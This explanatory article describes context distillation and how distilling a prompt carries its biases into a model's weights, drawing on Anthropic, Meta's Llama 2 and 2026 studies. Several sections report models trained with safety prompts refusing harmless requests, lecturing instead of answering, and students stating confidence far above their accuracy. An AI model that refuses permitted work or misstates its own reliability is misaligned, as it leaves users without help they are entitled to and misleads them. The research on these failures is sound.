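# How prompted behaviour is distilled into model weights, and what happens to its biases

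## How a prompt's effect is moved into a model's weights

Context distillation trains a language model to behave without a prompt the way it would with one. Developers use it to make a prompt's effect permanent. The training copies the whole effect, including any bias the prompt introduced, and leaves in place any bias the prompt failed to remove.

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The probabilities depend on the text and on the model's weights, also called parameters. These are numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and normally stay fixed while people use the model. A developer who wants a chatbot to be brief, or to act as a bank's assistant, usually adds a system prompt,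 a passage before the conversation that tells the model how to behave. The prompt doesn't change the weights, so the model stops behaving that way if the developer deletes the prompt.

Bias here means a systematic tendency in a model's outputs that the task does not justify. Examples include preferring one brand of phone for no reason, rating a job applicant lower because of their name, and repeating a verbal habit across many answers. Another common bias is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear or adopting their stated view regardless of the evidence.

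A prompt may introduce a bias that the model did not have, and training then writes that bias into the weights. Alternatively, the weights may already contain the bias (a parameter-level distortion), and a developer writes an instruction to counter it (a prompt-level correction). In that case, it is an open question how much of the bias the instruction removes, and whether training on the corrected behaviour removes that much permanently.

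### Why a developer would give up the prompt

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) introduced context distillation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, noting that a prompt wastes computation and memory every time the model answers and takes up space in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, needed 11 times fewer tokens to run the distilled model on a set of language tasks than to run the same model with its instructions.

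Another reason to train a prompt's effect into the weights is reliability, since a prompt's influence tends to fade as a conversation grows longer. In *Prompt Baking*, Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) trained personas into the weights and found that they held nearly steady over long dialogues, while the prompted versions weakened. Secrecy is also a reason. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *When Context Returns* that a prompt left in place may expose sensitive instructions to users.

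However, every new prompt needs its own round of training, which *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes as too slow for interactive use. Bias also becomes harder to spot and remove. Anyone who has the system prompt can read it and easily find and delete a line that favours one brand, but nobody can read a change to the weights that way.

### The objective

Distillation in general means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. It can be cheap: the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes researchers doing it with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. In context distillation the teacher and the student usually start as the same model with the same weights. The only difference is that the teacher sees the prompt, so its special behaviour comes from the prompt and not from extra training. That makes it a prompted teacher. Charakorn,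 Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, give the quantity that training makes as small as possible, which in slightly simplified notation is:

KL( p(y|x,C) || p_student(y|x) )

Here x is an input, such as a user's question, C is the prompt, and y is a possible response. The teacher produces y with probability p(y|x,C) when given the prompt and the input, and the student produces y with probability p_student(y|x) when given the input alone. Training averages the quantity over many inputs and changes only the student's weights.

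KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P || Q) = sum over all outcomes v of P(v) × log( P(v) / Q(v) )

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetrical, so the order of P and Q matters.

Suppose a shopping assistant has to recommend one of two equally good products, A and B. A fair model would pick A half the time, but the base model picks it 80% of the time. A developer adds a prompt asking for even treatment, and the rate falls to 60%. This prompted model is the teacher, and the student starts as the base model without the prompt. Training has to reduce the divergence from teacher to student, which starts at 0.6 × log(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.2), or about 0.105 with natural logarithms.

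Fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples, can move a prompt's effect into the model's weights. It can change every weight, but a form called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains far fewer numbers. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to them. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, a LoRA of rank 8 trains 65,536. Bhargava and colleagues used LoRA to train the effects of their prompts into the model. Fine-tuning can also learn from preferences instead of imitating a teacher's probabilities. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same question and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

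### One training step, off-policy and on-policy

In off-policy distillation, the method Snell and colleagues used, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. At each step, the teacher, whose weights stay fixed, reads the prompt and a question from the training set and writes a response. In the shopping example, it recommends A with probability 60%. The student then reads the question and the teacher's response, without the prompt, and produces its own probabilities for each token. The loss is the divergence between the two sets of probabilities, added up over the response. At the token where the choice is made, training lowers the student's internal score for A in proportion to the student's probability minus the teacher's, 0.8 − 0.6, and raises the score for B by the same amount. The correction shrinks to zero as the student's probability for A approaches 60%.

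During training, such a student only continues the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares this method to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves come in positions a novice will rarely reach. On-policy distillation is more like having a coach grade every move of the novice's own games.

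*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applied that idea to prompts. The student reads the question without the prompt and writes a response, so at first it recommends A 80% of the time. The teacher reads the prompt, the question and the student's response, and computes its own probability for each token at each point. The update then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. A common shortcut, described in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026), scores only the tokens that the student wrote. A response recommending A then scores log(0.6/0.8), about −0.29, and becomes less likely, while one recommending B scores log(0.4/0.2), about +0.69, and becomes more likely.

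Ye and colleagues also replaced the forward KL divergence with the reverse KL. The forward KL, used in the objective above, puts the teacher's distribution first and averages over what the teacher would write. Its penalty grows without limit as the student's probability for something the teacher does produce approaches zero, so the student does well by covering every option the teacher uses. The reverse KL puts the student's distribution first and averages over what the student would write. It heavily penalises the student for responses that the teacher would hardly ever give, so the student does well by keeping to responses to which the teacher gives high probability, even if it drops some of them.

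Song and Zheng illustrate the difference with a teacher distribution that has two separate humps and a student that can form only one. Under forward KL, the student's hump spreads over both and puts a good deal of probability in the gap between them, where the teacher has little. Under reverse KL, it covers only one of them. Song and Zheng treat the direction of the KL and the source of the text as separate choices, although forward KL is often used with text the teacher generated and reverse KL with text the student generated.

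If the student can match the teacher exactly, the direction of the KL divergence makes no difference for a bias like the one in the example, because both directions reach zero at the same point, 60% A. Real training stops short of that point, so the choice could matter. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) warns that reverse KL may put too much probability on some of the outputs the teacher prefers, especially when the teacher is uncertain. If that happened here, the student would choose A more than 60% of the time, though this is an inference from the mathematics and not a measured result about bias.

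On-policy training is also weaker when the starting bias is extreme. A base model that recommends A 999 times in 1,000 will write very few responses recommending B, so a score based on sampled responses gives B little direct reinforcement. Song and Zheng make the general point that lowering the probability of a token the teacher disfavours does not indicate which token should replace it.

### What the student inherits

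KL is zero only when two distributions are equal. If training drives the average loss to zero, then p_student(y|x) = p(y|x,C) for essentially every question x of the kind used in training. Those probabilities determine any bias in the outputs, such as the share of recommendations for A, the average score for one group of applicants, or how often a favourite word appears. So the student has all the prompted teacher's biases to the same degree, and it recommends A 60% of the time without the prompt.

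The base model recommended A 30 points more often than the fair rate of 50%, and the prompt removed 20 of those points. The remaining 10 are the residual bias, which distillation leaves in the weights. More training on the same objective will not remove it, because the target is the teacher's 60% and a student that drifted down to 50% would have a higher loss. The same reasoning applies when a prompt creates a bias. If the base model had been fair and a prompt had pushed it to 80%, a perfect student would still recommend A 80% of the time after the developer deleted the prompt.

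This still roughly holds when the match is imperfect, provided the remaining KL divergence is small. By Pinsker's inequality, which Wang and colleagues use for a related bound, two models' probabilities of any event differ by at most the square root of half the KL divergence between them. A divergence of 0.005 therefore keeps the student within 5 percentage points of the teacher, or between 55% and 65% if the teacher is at 60%.

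The argument holds only for inputs like those in the training set. The loss contains no term for other inputs, so the student's behaviour on them depends on how the training generalises. A student that learned the correction from questions about phones might still favour A at the old rate when the question is about insurance, or it might apply the correction in full. Charakorn and colleagues warn that training on a single question risks overfitting, and recommend using many different questions for each prompt.

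An experiment by Snell and colleagues shows that poorly chosen training inputs can teach a student the wrong cue. They gave four classification tasks a number each and trained a student to do the right task when it saw the number, without instructions. Then they reshuffled the numbers and trained it again. In one version, each number appeared in training only with texts from its own task. The student scored 68% with the right number but still scored 61% with the wrong one, so it had mostly learned to recognise the texts. When the researchers mixed the texts across all the numbers, the student scored 70% with the right number and 16% with the wrong one. The instructions were the same in both versions, so the difference came from the choice of inputs.

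In practice, students may score below or above their prompted teachers rather than match them exactly. On another set of tasks in the same work, the prompted teacher scored 43.4 on a measure of overlap with reference answers, while distillation raised the student's score from 9.0 to 34.7. Ye and colleagues often found that students outscored their teachers. On medical exam questions, a small Llama model got 59.4% right without a prompt and 66.4% with one, while the student trained on-policy got 76.3% right without the prompt. These scores measure ability, and a bias may not follow the same pattern, but they are a reason to treat the 60% as a prediction to check.

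### Adding the prompt back, and the four measurements

A developer may well leave the old prompt in place after training, or put it back later as a precaution. Wang and colleagues point out that the standard loss constrains only how the student behaves without the prompt and leaves its behaviour with the prompt unconstrained.

One simple guess is that the prompt has the same effect on the distilled student as it had the first time. Because percentages can't go below zero or above 100, it is easier to measure this effect in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of B. The prompt lowered the probability of A from 80% to 60%, which lowered the log-odds from log(4), or 1.39, to log(1.5), or 0.41, a shift of about −0.98. The distilled student starts at 0.41, so the same shift would take it to about −0.58, which is a 36% chance of recommending A. The student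 would go from 10 points above an even split to 14 points below it, and so lean towards B instead of A.

It is an assumption that the two shifts add up. If the prompt had no effect when added back to a student that had already absorbed it, the rate would stay at 60%. If it had about two fifths of its original effect, the rate would be almost exactly 50%, and adding the prompt back would look like a good idea.

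*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that effects on a model's behaviour add in log-odds. The researchers combined examples in the prompt with changes along an activation direction, which is a direction in a model's internal state that corresponds to a trait or concept. Researchers find such a direction by averaging the internal state over inputs that show the trait and subtracting the average over contrasting inputs. They can then add it or take it away while the model runs. Bigelow and colleagues asked a Llama model yes-or-no questions about whether it would say things typical of a certain personality, and varied the number of examples and the strength of the added direction. A formula that adds the two effects in log-odds predicted the answers with a correlation of 0.98 on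 held-out data.

This only partly supports the 36% figure, because the experiment added a direction to the model's internal state instead of distilling a prompt, and its text was a series of examples instead of an instruction. In the same formula, the effect of examples grows more slowly than their number, so repeating the same material adds less than presenting it the first time. If a distilled prompt acts like a change in the model's starting point, repeating the prompt should produce the full shift again. If it acts more like a prompt still in the context, the repeat should have a weaker effect and the overcorrection should be smaller.

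A full test therefore needs four measurements of the same bias: before and after distillation, each with and without the prompt. Bhargava and colleagues compared models in these four conditions, though for task performance and not for bias. In the shopping example the recommendations for A would be:

| | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 80% | 60% |
| After distillation | 60%, if the student matches the teacher exactly | 36%, if the shifts in log-odds add up |

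The top row shows the size of the original bias and how much of it the prompt removes. Comparing the distilled model without the prompt to the base model with it shows how much of the correction reached the weights. The bottom row shows the prompt's effect on the distilled model. If the shift in log-odds there differs from the shift in the top row, the additive assumption is wrong for that case. All four numbers should come from questions the student did not train on, including some of a different kind from the training set, because a correction that works only on questions like those in the training set would otherwise look general.

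Without the bottom-right measurement, a developer cannot tell whether the old prompt is harmless, useful or damaging on the new model. Bhargava and colleagues found that prompting the trained model strengthened the trained-in behaviour, while Wang and colleagues found that it often lowered accuracy.

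## Anthropic's assistant prompt and Llama 2's safety prompt

The AI company Anthropic developed context distillation in 2021 while trying to make assistants out of models that could only continue a text. Askell and colleagues wanted an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless, and the simplest method they tried was a long prompt. Two of them wrote it as 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words long in total, between a person and an assistant that is always polite, helpful and accurate. A model given these conversations and then a new question tends to answer in the same way.

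None of the 14 conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation, yet the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour, and the prompt raised their scores on tests of harmlessness. The researchers attributed this to a "personality" that the models picked up from the conversations as a whole. A developer who reads a prompt closely may therefore still miss a tendency that the model infers from the prompt's general tone.

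### Distilling the 14 conversations

Anthropic could have fine-tuned its models on the text of the conversations, but the training set is tiny, so the models might have lost other abilities. Fine-tuning on a text also has a different effect from prompting with it. Askell and colleagues show this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model prompted with the list gives a very high probability to 64 coming next. A model fine-tuned on the list learns to count, but it doesn't give a high probability to 64 at the start of a fresh text. Similarly, fine-tuning on the conversations would make a model give a higher probability to texts that resemble them, while distillation trains it to respond as if the conversations were in its prompt.

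The researchers put the prompt in front of many samples of text. Half the samples came from ordinary training data, and half were questions and answers from the Stack Exchange websites, formatted as dialogues with an assistant. They ran their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, on each sample with the prompt. At every position, they stored the model's probabilities for the 50 most likely next tokens and grouped all other tokens into a 51st category. They then trained models of every size to match the stored probabilities without the prompt.

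Only the 52-billion-parameter student started with the same weights as its teacher. The smaller students learned from a larger model as well as from a prompt, so their gains could have come from either.

To test the result, Askell and colleagues wrote about 200 questions, each with a better and a worse answer, and measured how often a model favoured the better one. The prompt raised the scores, and larger models did better with it. Distillation did about as well as the prompt on many, but not all, of the team's tests. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, distillation slightly improved the largest models' scores.

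Both methods also reduced toxic language compared with the original models, by similar amounts in the larger models. However, the prompted and distilled models received each unfinished sentence inside a request for a non-toxic ending, while the original models received only the sentence, so some of the reduction may have come from the request.

Prompting and distillation also both slightly lowered accuracy on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, at every model size. The prompt made small models clearly worse at Python programming, apparently by confusing them, but improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. Because the same prompt can help one model and harm another, a developer has to measure its side effects on the model that will serve as the teacher.

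People who chatted with the models chose the prompted version over the distilled one about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues call weak evidence that distillation lost something. They also found that distillation's advantage over plain fine-tuning was much smaller when they gave both kinds of model a short prompt after training.

### Separate templates, and a prompt that made reviews positive

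Anthropic's student models received no instructions. Snell and colleagues made the method more general by letting the developer write one template for the teacher and another for the student. The student's template can keep a short description of the task, so training moves only the difference between the two templates into the weights. The developer also chooses which part of the teacher's output the student is trained to reproduce.

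This makes it possible to distil reasoning into direct answers. Snell and colleagues taught a small model to add numbers of up to eight digits by writing out its working, and then trained a student on the final answers alone. The student's accuracy on eight-digit sums without working rose from 0% to 94.7%. A model trained on the same data, first with the working and then with direct answers, reached only 72%. Removing the working also makes bias harder to inspect. If a teacher's written reasoning showed why it preferred one applicant, a student trained this way would give the same verdict without the reasons.

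In another experiment, Snell and colleagues came closer to distilling a bias on purpose. The teacher's prompt asked it to complete negative film reviews on a positive note, while the student's asked only for a completion. They used another model, GPT-3, to classify whether the results were positive. Training raised the student's average score from 0.24 to 0.96, about the same as the teacher's 0.94, even though the student's prompt still didn't ask for a positive ending.

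They also distilled prompts that replaced one fact with another and told the model to leave unrelated facts alone. If a prompt moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, the Louvre should stay in Paris. The student learned the edits, scoring 79% on rewordings of the edited fact, up from 34% before training. But it also picked up the prompt's unwanted effect on neighbouring facts, in a somewhat stronger form. The original model preferred the right answer on 80% of those facts, the prompted teacher on 58% despite the instruction, and the student on 48%.

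### Safety context distillation in Llama 2

In 2023, Meta used context distillation in the widely released chat version of its Llama 2 models. It was one of several stages of safety training, and it began with adversarial prompts, which people had written to draw out unsafe answers.

Meta added a short safety instruction, or preprompt, before each request, such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant". It used templates to produce many versions with adjectives like "respectful" and "wise". The model's answer was usually safer with the preprompt than without it. Meta then fine-tuned the model on the original requests paired with the safer answers, leaving out the preprompt. It trained on the answers themselves, whereas Anthropic trained on stored probabilities.

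Meta also tried preprompts for particular kinds of risk. For misinformation, the preprompt told the model to refute the false claim, supply evidence and point the user to further reading. These tailored preprompts raised safety scores more than the general ones. The scores came from a separate safety reward model, which Meta had trained on people's judgements of which answers were safer.

When Meta applied the method to ordinary requests, the model's answers got worse and it refused more questions that it should have answered. Meta therefore used the method only on adversarial prompts. Even there it could make a good answer worse, because the model tended to give too much weight to the preprompt and raise generic concerns.

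In one of Meta's examples, a user asked whether the Republican Party uses an elephant as its symbol because its members are fat and lazy. Without distillation, the model said no and explained that the symbol came from a 19th-century cartoon by Thomas Nast. With distillation, it lectured the user about stereotypes and never explained the elephant. Another user asked why other people think they like fried chicken. The original answer offered possible reasons, including a stereotype about African Americans, while the distilled one said it was wrong to make assumptions about people's tastes.

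The preprompt greatly improved answers that had scored badly but often lowered the scores of those that had scored well. Fine-tuning on every preprompted answer would have taught the model both effects, so Meta compared the answers to each request with and without the preprompt, and kept the preprompted one only if the safety reward model scored it higher.

A filter of this kind removes only the faults that its score measures. The safety reward model did not measure usefulness, and Meta's own examples show that an answer can score higher for safety but much lower for helpfulness. In one, a user asks the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invites her out for a slice. A version of Llama 2 trained without safety data accepted, and scored 0.58 for safety and 0.84 for helpfulness. The version trained with the most safety data declined the invitation as inappropriate, and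 scored 0.70 and 0.04. A filter based only on safety scores would have kept the refusal. Meta avoided much of this problem by leaving harmless requests out of the distillation, so the remedy depended on sorting the requests correctly.

Meta also counted refusals on 210 harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", which is a sweet. As Meta added more safety data, the refusal rate on these questions rose from 15% to 27%. On ordinary questions, it rose only from 0.006% to 0.05%. These figures cover safety training in general, so they do not show how much of the increase came from distilled preprompts.

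Other developers saw distillation as a way to avoid the same problem. *Aya Model* (2024) describes a multilingual model that rejected an average of 88% of harmful requests when a translated safety preamble was added. But such preambles were already known to make models refuse harmless requests too, so the developers proposed safety context distillation instead. A permanent prompt affects every conversation, while distillation lets developers choose which requests to train on. The training may still affect how the model responds to other requests.

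### Safety prompts in 2026

More recent work suggests that the loss of ability is now small, but needless refusals are still a problem. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used on-policy distillation to train safety prompts into five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They prompted the teacher to refuse harmful requests, and used a different prompt for harmless ones that instructed it to help and not to refuse.

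The researchers compared this with an off-policy method called ThinkSafe, which is close to what Meta did. The model writes refusals with the help of a prompt, a classifier removes the unsafe ones, and fine-tuning copies the rest. Averaging the results for the five models gives the following figures:

| | Before training | Off-policy | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to harmful requests | 54.1% | 17.2% | 12.5% |
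| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.7% | 9.9% | 7.0% |
| Score on reasoning and coding tests | 68.3 | 64.8 | 67.9 |

On-policy training made the models much safer and lowered their ability scores by less than half a point on average, though the smallest model lost nearly four points. The off-policy method lowered scores by 3.5 points on average. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to where in an answer the safety prompt has its effect. The prompted and unprompted models differ most in the first ten or so tokens, which largely determine whether the model refuses. On-policy training makes its biggest corrections there and leaves the rest of the answer mostly unchanged, while off-policy fine-tuning trains the model to imitate every token of a fixed text.

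Refusals of harmless requests became about ten times as common, even though the teacher's prompt for those requests forbade refusing. The student therefore probably learned to refuse from the harmful requests and overgeneralised, rather than copying refusals from the teacher's answers to harmless ones. Llama 2's over-refusal could have arisen either way, and Meta's filter would have dealt only with bad answers in the training set.

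The wording of the safety prompt also matters. In a smaller experiment on three models, Fu and colleagues compared a mild instruction to refuse harmful requests with a strict one that also ruled out safer versions and academic discussion. With the mild prompt, one model with 1.7 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 42% of the requests in a standard test and refused essentially no ordinary harmless requests. With the strict prompt, it gave harmful answers to 9% and refused 19% of the harmless requests. On average, all three models refused more harmless requests with the strictest prompt than with the mildest, although the results varied a lot with the mix of training data. Fu and colleagues nevertheless write that stronger prompts brought no corresponding rise in over-refusal.

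The choice of KL divergence had a similar effect. On the smallest model, forward KL gave 11.8% harmful answers and 10.3% needless refusals, while an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL gave 15.4% and 6.4%. Fu and colleagues chose the mixture because users notice needless refusals most.

### Choosing what the student learns from

A much larger side effect appeared when the training set contained only refusals. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. They prompted Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to refuse about 40,000 manipulative requests, and tried again with stronger instructions when it failed to refuse. They then fine-tuned the model on those refusals without the prompt.

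Refusals of manipulative requests rose from 9.5% to 84.8%. On three general tests of harmfulness, unsafe answers fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, although the training had covered only politics. But on XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, refusals rose from 2% to 74%. The training set was selected, in that every request in it deserved a refusal, but the model still learned to refuse safe questions. As the previous section explained, the loss places no constraint on inputs outside the training set.

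Training only on harmful requests need not go this badly. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) used a teacher made by adding an activation direction for refusal, not by prompting, and this teacher refused harmless requests as consistently as harmful ones. The student trained on just 100 harmful requests, and the loss counted only 50 tokens typical of refusals. On one model with 7 billion parameters, the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, and the average score for general ability hardly changed. A student that refused everything would have scored far lower on ability, but those tests consist of ordinary tasks, so they give little evidence of how the student handles harmless questions that sound dangerous.

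The wording of the refusals may be part of the problem. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates safety answers into a stock statement, such as an apology for being unable to help, and the reason that follows. Models trained on both parts relied more on superficial cues in a request and refused more harmless requests. Models trained only on the reasons still refused harmful requests, with fewer mistakes. A distilled safety prompt is likely to produce many near-identical apologies, so a developer could reduce refusals of harmless requests by removing the apologies before training.

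The other approach is to add harmless examples. López-Ávila and colleagues found that the source and subject of these examples made a large difference. In a version with less extreme over-refusal, they mixed in about 5,000 general requests with answers from another model, and the student refused 15.2% of the XSTest questions. When they used the original model's answers instead, the rate fell to 5.2%, but unsafe answers increased modestly elsewhere.

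They also wrote harmless counterparts to the manipulative requests, on the same political topics, and trained the student to respond to these as the original model did without the prompt. On new pairs of requests, this cut refusals of the harmless requests from 32.9% to 4.2%, but it also cut refusals of the manipulative ones from 91.9% to 87.7%.

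## Putting the prompt back after distillation, and the overconfident student

Developers also distil prompts that help a model with a particular job. Ye and colleagues did this in February 2026 with two prompts that another team had optimised automatically. One helps a model answer multiple-choice medical questions. The other is a safety prompt that, unlike Meta's, helps a model decide whether a piece of text is hateful or otherwise harmful.

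They used three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each student learned from a prompted teacher of the same size, whose weights stayed fixed, and then answered 500 new questions per task without the prompt. These are the average accuracies for the three models:

| | Original model, no prompt | Original model with the prompt | Off-policy student, no prompt | On-policy student, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
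| Medical questions | 58.1% | 63.7% | 68.2% | 71.8% |
| Harmful content | 56.8% | 72.5% | 79.2% | 80.3% |

On-policy training beat off-policy training in five of six comparisons and trailed by 0.2 points in the sixth. Students trained either way beat the prompted teacher every time. Ye and colleagues suggest, for a related experiment, that the student benefits from training questions the teacher never learned from.

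Distillation can also affect tasks the prompt doesn't cover. When Ye and colleagues distilled the safety prompt into a smaller Qwen model, on-policy training preserved its accuracy on medical questions, while the off-policy student ended about 4 points lower. But on-policy training doesn't always protect other abilities. When Wang and colleagues later distilled a medical prompt into a Llama model on-policy, for 100 steps instead of 50, its accuracy on harmful content fell substantially.

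### When the distilled prompt returns

Ye and colleagues tested their students only without the prompt. Wang and colleagues built on the same code and tested students both ways. They found that putting the prompt back often lowered accuracy, even though the student had already absorbed it. They attribute this to the standard loss, which doesn't constrain how the student behaves with the prompt. Training still changes that behaviour, because the student uses the same weights with and without the prompt.

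Wang and colleagues measured how often the returning prompt spoils a correct answer:

Harm = P( wrong with the prompt | right without it )

The tests covered 14 configurations. Eight paired each of four models with the medical and harmful-content tasks, four used text games with a prompt giving strategy advice, and two used mathematics with general problem-solving advice. In eight of the 14, restoring the prompt lowered accuracy and turned many correct answers into wrong ones. In some others the prompt still helped, which suggests that the student had only partly absorbed it. In the rest it made little difference.

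Four of the configurations show the range. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target, and in FrozenLake, the player crosses a grid without falling into a hole. In both games here, a model with 1.7 billion parameters learned from one with 4 billion.

| | Before, no prompt | Before, with prompt | After, no prompt | After, with prompt | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, Llama 3.2 3B | 60.0% | 73.2% | 74.8% | 65.3% | 15.7% |
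| Sokoban, Qwen3 1.7B | 27.3% | 27.3% | 51.0% | 32.8% | 35.7% |
| FrozenLake, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 73.4% | 86.5% | 5.6% |
| Harmful content, Qwen3 8B | 79.3% | 79.9% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 5.5% |

In the first row, the prompt raised accuracy by 13 points before distillation and lowered it by almost 10 afterwards. This was the worst case among the question-answering tasks. In six of these eight configurations, the prompt had originally raised accuracy by between 3 and 14 points. After distillation, it lowered accuracy in four of the six and in the other two raised it by less than half as much as before. The overcorrection to 36% in the shopping example assumes that the prompt has its full effect a second time, which would be wrong if bias followed the same pattern.

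Chance affects the harm rates for the games and mathematics, where the models sampled at random and some answers would have changed anyway. On the question-answering tasks, the models always chose the most probable token, so any change in an answer came from the prompt. A small Qwen model solved 61.7% of the mathematics problems without the prompt and 61.6% with it, yet its harm rate was 15.9%, probably partly because of chance. The results tables also omit harm rates for the original models, so it's unclear how often the same prompts overturned correct answers before distillation.

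On the harmful-content task, with the teacher fixed at 8 billion parameters, harm was higher for larger students. Larger students also gave longer answers, and Wang and colleagues conjecture that small differences between prompted and unprompted behaviour build up over a longer answer.

### No-Context Anchoring

An obvious remedy is to train the student to match the teacher both with and without the prompt. Wang and colleagues tried this on the medical questions, and the student's accuracy with the prompt fell sharply to about 66% early in training, then slowly recovered. They explain that the prompted and unprompted student can each be close to the teacher but far from each other, for example if the teacher has two good ways of answering and each settles on a different one.

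Their own method, No-Context Anchoring, compares the two versions directly:

Loss = KL( q(y|x) || p(y|x,C) ) + β × KL( q(y|x) || q(y|x,C) )

Here p is the teacher, which sees the prompt C, and q is the student, with or without the prompt. The first term is ordinary on-policy distillation. The second penalises the student for behaving differently when the prompt is present. The second term's update treats q(y|x) as a constant, so it pulls the prompted behaviour towards the unprompted behaviour and never the reverse. The weight β was 0.5 in most configurations. The method reuses responses the student has already written and adds only one pass through the model per training step.

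Anchoring reduced harm in 12 of the 14 configurations, and by an average of 7.2 percentage points across all 14. In the Llama medical example, harm fell from 15.7% to 1.6%, and accuracy with the prompt rose from 65.3% to 75.3%, while accuracy without it barely changed. But three of the text games account for about two thirds of the total reduction. Harm fell by less than 4 points in five of the 12 configurations that improved, and Wang and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

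Harm rose in the other two configurations, where the prompt had still been useful after ordinary distillation. In the FrozenLake example, anchoring raised the student's win rate without the prompt by only about a point but lowered its win rate with the prompt from 86.5% to 70.1%, and harm rose from 5.6% to 13.3%. A developer should therefore check whether the prompt still helps before training the model to ignore it.

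### Correcting a distilled model with a later prompt

Suppose a developer distils an anti-bias prompt, finds that some bias remains and puts the prompt back to remove the rest. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the prompt may have a weaker effect than it did the first time, or even the opposite effect. Perfect anchoring would prevent overcorrection, but it would also prevent the prompt from removing the remaining bias. A shopping assistant that recommends product A 60% of the time would still do so when the prompt returned.

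A newly written instruction is a different case, because neither term of the loss contains it. The main experiments put back the prompt the student had learned from, so they reveal little about how a distilled model responds to a new one. Anchoring might even make a model less responsive to similar instructions, though nobody appears to have tested this.

These are also tests of accuracy, not bias. A prompt can make a model wrong more often without biasing its errors in any direction. It can also change which of two equally good products a model recommends, and the harm rate would not capture that change because neither answer is wrong.

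### A teacher that has seen the answer

Distillation can also transfer a bias that nobody wrote into the prompt. In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher's prompt often contains information about the particular question, such as a worked solution. This information justifies the teacher's confidence, but the student has to answer without it.

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 7 billion parameters on 100 mathematics problems. It was right 30% of the time on its own and 98% of the time when its prompt included a full solution. A teacher with the solution that reported 98% confidence would be well calibrated, since its confidence would match its accuracy. A student without the solution that copied this confidence but was still right 30% of the time would overstate its chances by 68 percentage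 points.

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that the student becomes overconfident whenever the teacher's extra information helps. In their experiments, each response ends with a statement such as "Confidence: 0.85", and the distillation loss covers those tokens as well as the answer. A calibrated student should report μ(x), its true chance of answering question x correctly. The teacher also has information z, and its chance of answering correctly is μ_T(x,z). When z helps, μ_T(x,z) is higher than μ(x) on average, so a student that learns the teacher's confidence will tend to overstate its own chance of being correct. The student cannot work out μ_T(x,z) either, because it does not have z.

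The design of the teacher's prompt probably contributed to the student's overconfidence. The context that Zhang, Peng and colleagues gave the teacher normally included a confidence score near 1.0, which encouraged high confidence whatever the student had written. In principle, a teacher given the solution could report low confidence when it scored a wrong answer from the student.

They also argue that training on a better-informed teacher makes the student's probabilities too concentrated in general. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, reach a different conclusion for forward KL. They prove that the best a student can do is to average the teacher's probabilities over all the hidden information consistent with what the student sees:

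p*(a|s) = average over r of q(a|s,r)

Here s is what the student sees, r is the hidden information, a is the next token and q is the teacher. This average is at least as spread out as the teacher's distributions typically are.

The two arguments are compatible if distillation affects answers and stated confidence differently. Suppose two problems look alike to the student, but the solution shown to the teacher gives answer A for one and answer B for the other. The teacher assigns 99% probability to A in the first case and to B in the second, and outputs "99% confident" both times. The student learns the average of the two, so it chooses A and B half the time each. Its stated confidence is still 99%, because the teacher's was 99% in both cases.

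### How overconfident the students became

Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on science questions and on tasks that require using software tools. In one version of the training, the teacher saw an expert's demonstration for each question. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
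| Science, original model | 31.0% | 89.7% | +58.7 points |
| Science, distilled | 49.1% | 97.2% | +48.1 points |
| Science, distilled with repair | 50.0% | 38.2% | −11.8 points |
| Tools, original model | 64.7% | 97.1% | +32.4 points |
| Tools, distilled | 67.6% | 99.6% | +32.0 points |
| Tools, distilled with repair | 70.6% | 69.9% | −0.7 points |

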